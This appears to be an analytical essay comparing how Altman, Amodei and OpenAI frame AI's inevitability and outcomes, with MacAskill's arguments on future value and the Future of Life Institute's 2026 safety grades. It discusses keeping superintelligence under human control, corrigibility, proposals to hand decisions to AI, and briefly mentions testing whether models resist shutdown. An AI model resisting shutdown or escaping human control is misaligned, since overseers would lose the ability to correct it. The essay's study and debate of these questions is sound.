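The table sorts four company texts by whether the writers treat each outcome as inevitable, likely or dependent on people's choices. The labels are rough, because the same writer can sound certain in one paragraph and doubtful in the next.

| Text | Advanced AI arrives | People avoid catastrophe | The world that follows is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) | Inevitable: its basic development "seems inevitable" | Depends on choices: the risks are "not predetermined" | Many benefits likely, but liberal democracy "not guaranteed" |
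| Altman, *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) | Inevitable: "the takeoff has started" | Depends on choices: "We do need to solve the safety issues" | Likely: "we'll all get better stuff" |
| Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) | Inevitable: a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable" | Depends on choices: "deeply unclear" whether society is mature enough | Likely for a civilisation that reaches "adulthood" |
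| OpenAI, *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) | Depends on choices: limits on superintelligence | Depends on choices: people must keep control | Depends on choices: "the kind of world we want to build" |

Until November 2026, the leaders were most certain that advanced AI would arrive. In 2025 Altman wrote, "Intelligence too cheap to meter is well within grasp," echoing Lewis Strauss's promise about electricity.

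Mowshowitz objected in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine, "when very clearly the default is for everything to be not fine". That is a fair criticism of the tone of Altman's essay, but Altman does make solving alignment the first step of his plan. OpenAI also wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it was cautious about assuming "alignment by default" from current training methods.

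Altman seems to take much more for granted about what happens after alignment. Apart from wide access to superintelligence, he relies mostly on society's ability to adapt. He writes that with abundant intelligence and energy, people could in theory have anything else. The only other condition he gives is "good governance", which he puts in brackets.

Amodei's comparison of AI with adolescence has a similar gap. Teenagers who survive become adults without deciding to, so the comparison suggests that a civilisation that survives the dangers will turn out well. He does say that people in his good future used AI "with skill and compassion", but people might not use it that way.

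Amodei is also less certain that powerful AI will arrive than the word "inevitable" suggests. Later in the same essay he admits that AI may not advance anywhere near as fast as he imagines. In June 2026 he called powerful AI "likely" if current trends continued for another year or two.

OpenAI's position has changed the most. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), its first reason for building the technology was that "it's going to lead to a much better world". By November 2026, Altman and Brockman were writing that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They still thought it imperative to keep building smarter AI, so they were ruling out only superintelligence that people couldn't control.

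### The record of inevitability claims

People were predicting an unstoppable technological transformation long before AI companies existed. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) starts with the historian Henry Adams, who noticed in 1904 that coal output kept doubling and derived a "Law of Acceleration" from it. He later extended the law to human thought and predicted that by 2025 at the latest, progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity". Altman announced the takeoff in 2025, but the match is coincidental, since Adams based his forecast on coal.

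In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge made the first published claim that a technological singularity was inevitable. He thought nobody could yet predict how it would happen, but called this "not important". Ten years later he also argued that competition made it inevitable, because superintelligent machines would be so valuable that people would do anything to build them first.

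The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that although each technology eventually stops improving, a new one then takes over, so progress as a whole stays exponential. He traced this pattern back to the Big Bang. He expected the Singularity in the mid-2040s and called it humanity's "destiny".

Altman wrote in 2021 that the coming changes were "unstoppable". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, made a similar argument in a 2023 book, partly by treating technology as a force with its own logic. Two years later he led a new Microsoft team to build what he called "humanist superintelligence", which would "work for, in service of, people and humanity", according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*. He apparently thinks AI's arrival is inevitable but people can still choose what kind they get.

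Fisher and Severini call the belief that AI will inevitably transform society "strong transformationalism", and the belief that it probably will "weak transformationalism". The weak version is much easier to defend because it requires current trends to continue and superintelligence to be possible, whereas the strong version requires certainty about both.

The sceptics' forecasts haven't done well either. In 2005 the physicist Theodore Modis fitted a levelling-off curve to internet use and expected use to stop growing at about 72% of the population, but in the United States it has reached about 92%. Fisher and Severini also cite economists who doubted that AI trained on human examples could do much better than humans. AI's progress since then has weakened that argument considerably.

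Rapid progress depended on companies choosing to pay for it, so a correct forecast of that progress doesn't show that it was inevitable. Barkett complains that talk of a natural path leaves this choice out. When a company leader calls AI inevitable, he is partly describing his own plans. Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was and raced to build it first.

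### Why avoiding catastrophe may not be enough

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks the future could fall far short of what was possible even if advanced AI arrives and nobody loses control of it. In *Better Futures* (2025), he argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives matters roughly as much as making sure it survives.

*No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in that series by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, argues that a great future is a narrow target. They define a eutopia as a future at least 90% as good as the best one humanity could feasibly reach. They count a future as "best" if it turns out better than 9,999 out of 10,000 possible futures.

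MacAskill thinks most people asked to picture utopia would describe today's society without its worst faults and with plenty of what people already want. Most of the companies' visions fit that description. MacAskill suspects that, compared with the best future humanity could achieve, such a world would be only slightly better than today's. People could also make a terrible moral mistake without noticing, for example by creating digital minds that can suffer and giving them no rights.

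Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the value of a future as a product of several factors to show how much a few mistakes could matter. Suppose there are ten independent factors, such as how people share power and how they treat animals. A society that scores 0.8 out of 1 on each sounds successful, but it reaches only about 11% of the possible value, because ten scores of 0.8 multiply to 0.107.

| Score on each of ten factors | Share of the possible value |
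|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

To reach a eutopia on this model, a society would have to get almost everything almost exactly right.

MacAskill also uses multiplication to compare improving the future with surviving to see it. He supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding extinction or an AI takeover this century, and that if it does, the future will be 10% as good as the best feasible one. He says these figures are close to his own views. The expected value of the future, as a share of the best, is then:

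- as things stand, 80% × 10% = 8%
- with no risk of extinction or takeover, 100% × 10% = 10%
- with the same risk but a slightly better future, 80% × 12.5% = 10%

If the world has a 20% risk of not surviving, and a surviving world would achieve 10% of the best possible value, removing the risk entirely would add two percentage points to the expected value. Raising the value of a surviving world from 10% to 12.5% would add the same amount, and making every surviving world as good as possible would add 72 points, or 36 times as much.

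MacAskill adds that a world which only narrowly escapes extinction is probably badly coordinated, so its future may be worse than average. This makes saving it somewhat less valuable than the calculation suggests.

If MacAskill is right, Amodei's argument for working where effort makes the most difference supports improving the future as well as preventing catastrophe. The quality of the future also depends on what people do, and fewer people are working to improve it.

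### What the argument depends on

The conclusion depends on whether it makes sense to multiply the factors. If the value of a future were the average of its ten scores, a society that scored 0.8 on each would reach 80% of the possible value instead of 11%. Many people would find the average more natural. They might think that a world of long, free and happy lives is already close to the best possible, even if its inhabitants never settled another galaxy.

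The factors may not be independent either. Suppose a society has an 80% chance of getting each of ten things right. If the ten are independent, its chance of getting them all right is about 11%. If it always gets either all ten right or all ten wrong, the chance is 80%. The real chance is probably somewhere in between, since people who think carefully about one moral question are likely to do better on others.

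MacAskill's standard is also very high. He acknowledges that a future that reaches 10% of the best feasible value could still be wonderful compared with the present. Someone who takes a person-affecting view and mainly wants people alive today to be healthy and free has much less reason to care about the missing 90%.

Multiplying scores between 0 and 1 can never give a negative number, but a future full of suffering might be worse than no future at all. If the average surviving world were worth −5%, removing the risk of extinction would lower the expected value from −4% to −5%. MacAskill takes such futures seriously, and in draft work estimates that suffering should count for perhaps 4 to 10 times as much as happiness. He suspects that missed opportunities will be more common than the creation of terrible things, so he generally prioritizes making good futures better, though he is far from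 certain.

MacAskill thinks the strongest objection is that nobody knows how to improve the distant future. Researchers can test whether a model resists shutdown, but they can't test whether a policy on digital minds will make the next thousand years go better. By his figures, work on the quality of the future would need to solve only a thirty-sixth as large a share of its problem to be worth as much as work on survival, but it might not achieve even that. Because of this, he claims only that the two kinds of work are "in the same ballpark".

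MacAskill thinks people have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, and that committing to a particular vision now would be a great mistake. Rather than have companies describe better utopias, he would aim for what he calls viatopia, a state of the world from which society can guide itself towards a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. In viatopia, the risk of extinction would be very low, many moral views could flourish and people would make major decisions carefully.

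Barkett and MacAskill both want to keep alternatives open. Barkett's reason is distrust of the companies' authority, while MacAskill's is that everyone, including the companies' critics, is probably wrong about what a good future would be.

### Whether people or AI could settle it later

Even if only a narrow range of futures would be good, people may still reach one. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the problem to sailing to a small uninhabited island, which is hard to reach by luck but can be found with good navigation. Good navigation stands for most people coming to agree on the right moral view and acting on it. The expedition can also succeed if only a small boat lands, which stands for a few people holding the right view and trading with the rest.

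MacAskill thinks moral progress is unlikely to be enough to bring people to agreement, even though they have made progress before and could make more once everybody has excellent AI advisers. People could just as easily ask their advisers how to get more of what they already want. Trade might work better, because people can give up things they care little about to others who care a lot about them. But trade also gives groups a reason to threaten to do whatever others most dread, in order to win concessions.

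A related argument is that if researchers can build a superintelligence that reliably does what people want, people could ask it what a good future would be and how to reach it. They would not need to settle these questions now and could concentrate on avoiding catastrophe. This argument appeals to a company because the only problem left is the technical one its own researchers are working on.

Someone has to decide whose instructions the AI follows before anyone can ask its advice. A perfectly obedient AI would serve a dictator as readily as a parliament. MacAskill therefore wants advanced AI to have good values of its own in addition to being corrigible, or willing to accept correction. But then its developers must choose those values early, when they may still choose the wrong ones.

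Early choices may also be hard to undo. *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay in MacAskill's series, argues that advanced AI could soon give people much greater control over the future and reduce the upheavals that would normally end a regime. Postponing the hard questions works only if nobody settles them by force in the meantime, so it requires some planning now.

In November 2026 Axios reported that people at Anthropic had discussed giving AI authority, and that some of them thought sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decisions, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he believed people should surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency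 or security.

His reply rules out government by AI but not asking AI for advice. The difference may be hard to maintain, because officials could stop checking the advice of an AI that is nearly always right and works much faster than any committee. This is close to Altman and Brockman's worry about aligned AI that people can't control.

### What the companies have planned

A company that doesn't take a good outcome for granted needs plans to keep control of its models, share their benefits, limit anyone's power over them, and find out if it was wrong.

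The companies have written most about control. Besides limits on superintelligence, OpenAI proposed in November 2026 that developers should have to prove their safeguards are good enough before passing each new capability threshold. It wants to measure progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

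OpenAI's proposal would require a developer to stop if it couldn't prove its safeguards, so Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, was too harsh when he called it a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". But OpenAI is asking all AI labs to agree on the limits, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, and the proposal doesn't restrain anyone until they do.

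OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written more bluntly in September that the time called for "extreme caution" and that he was concerned no one was prepared for what continued progress would bring, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026).

The companies' plans for sharing benefits are vaguer. In "Abundant Intelligence", Altman warned that with too little computing power, people might have to choose between curing cancer and tutoring every student on earth. "No one wants to make that choice," he wrote, "so let's go build." More computers would help, but someone would still have to decide what to use them for first and who gets the results. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that people around the world should democratically decide the limits on AI systems, but admitted that it didn't yet know how to design a process for this.

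OpenAI wrote in *Introducing AI Futures* that no one company or oligopoly should control the economy or "the basic architecture of human society". Amodei called in January for legal limits on AI-powered surveillance because he feared that AI could make totalitarian rule possible worldwide. These statements would matter more if they came with limits on the companies' own leaders. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, reviewed the companies in 2026 and recommended that OpenAI's leaders give up their ability to overrule the company's internal safety advisers. The institute also found it unclear who at Google DeepMind, apart from its executives, could stop a model's release.

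OpenAI acknowledges most clearly that it could be wrong. In *Our principles*, it says the future is so unpredictable that it must be ready to change its positions, and it promises to explain when, how and why its principles change. It also expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before going further. This is sensible, but a company can use the same flexibility to drop a promise that has become hard to keep. The plan would be better if OpenAI said in advance what evidence would make it change course, and in which direction.

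Amodei's policy work comes closer to such a plan. In June 2026 he wrote that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had so far mostly asked for laws that "preserve optionality", such as transparency rules and controls on chip exports. These help governments act later if the danger turns out to be real. He admitted that these measures weren't enough.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, reviewers graded nine companies on how well they are preparing for AI that could threaten humanity's survival or escape human control. The table gives selected grades.

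| Company | Existential safety | Safety frameworks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D | C | C |
| Meta | F | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D− | D− |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Existential safety was the industry's weakest area, and companies had also done poorly on it in the previous edition, getting Ds and Fs (Kulp (2025), in *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*). The reviewers gave some credit to Anthropic's filters for dangerous requests, OpenAI's call for new governing institutions, Google DeepMind's promises to monitor its models and Meta's provisions on loss of control, but they judged these efforts "entirely inadequate". They also questioned the companies' reliance on studying models' inner workings and written reasoning, because "detection is not prevention".

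Seven experts on AI and its governance graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including four indicators on existential safety. They chose their own weights and judged each company against an absolute standard, and the institute averaged their grades. The D+ for Anthropic and OpenAI therefore means that the reviewers thought both were doing badly at a very hard task, though better than the other companies.

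The grades have several weaknesses. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's pauses and Amodei's call for pacing. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers relied largely on public information and that four companies, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, didn't answer the institute's survey. A company with good private plans could therefore have got a bad grade. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* warns that the scores don't certify how safe any particular model is in use.

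Reviewers gave Anthropic and OpenAI the same grade for existential safety, although Amodei had written far more than Altman about how much depended on people's choices. They also complained that reassuring public messages from the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI didn't match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation.

None of the six areas is mainly about who should benefit from AI or how people should decide what to do with it. A company could therefore get top marks for existential safety without any plan for the world that follows.
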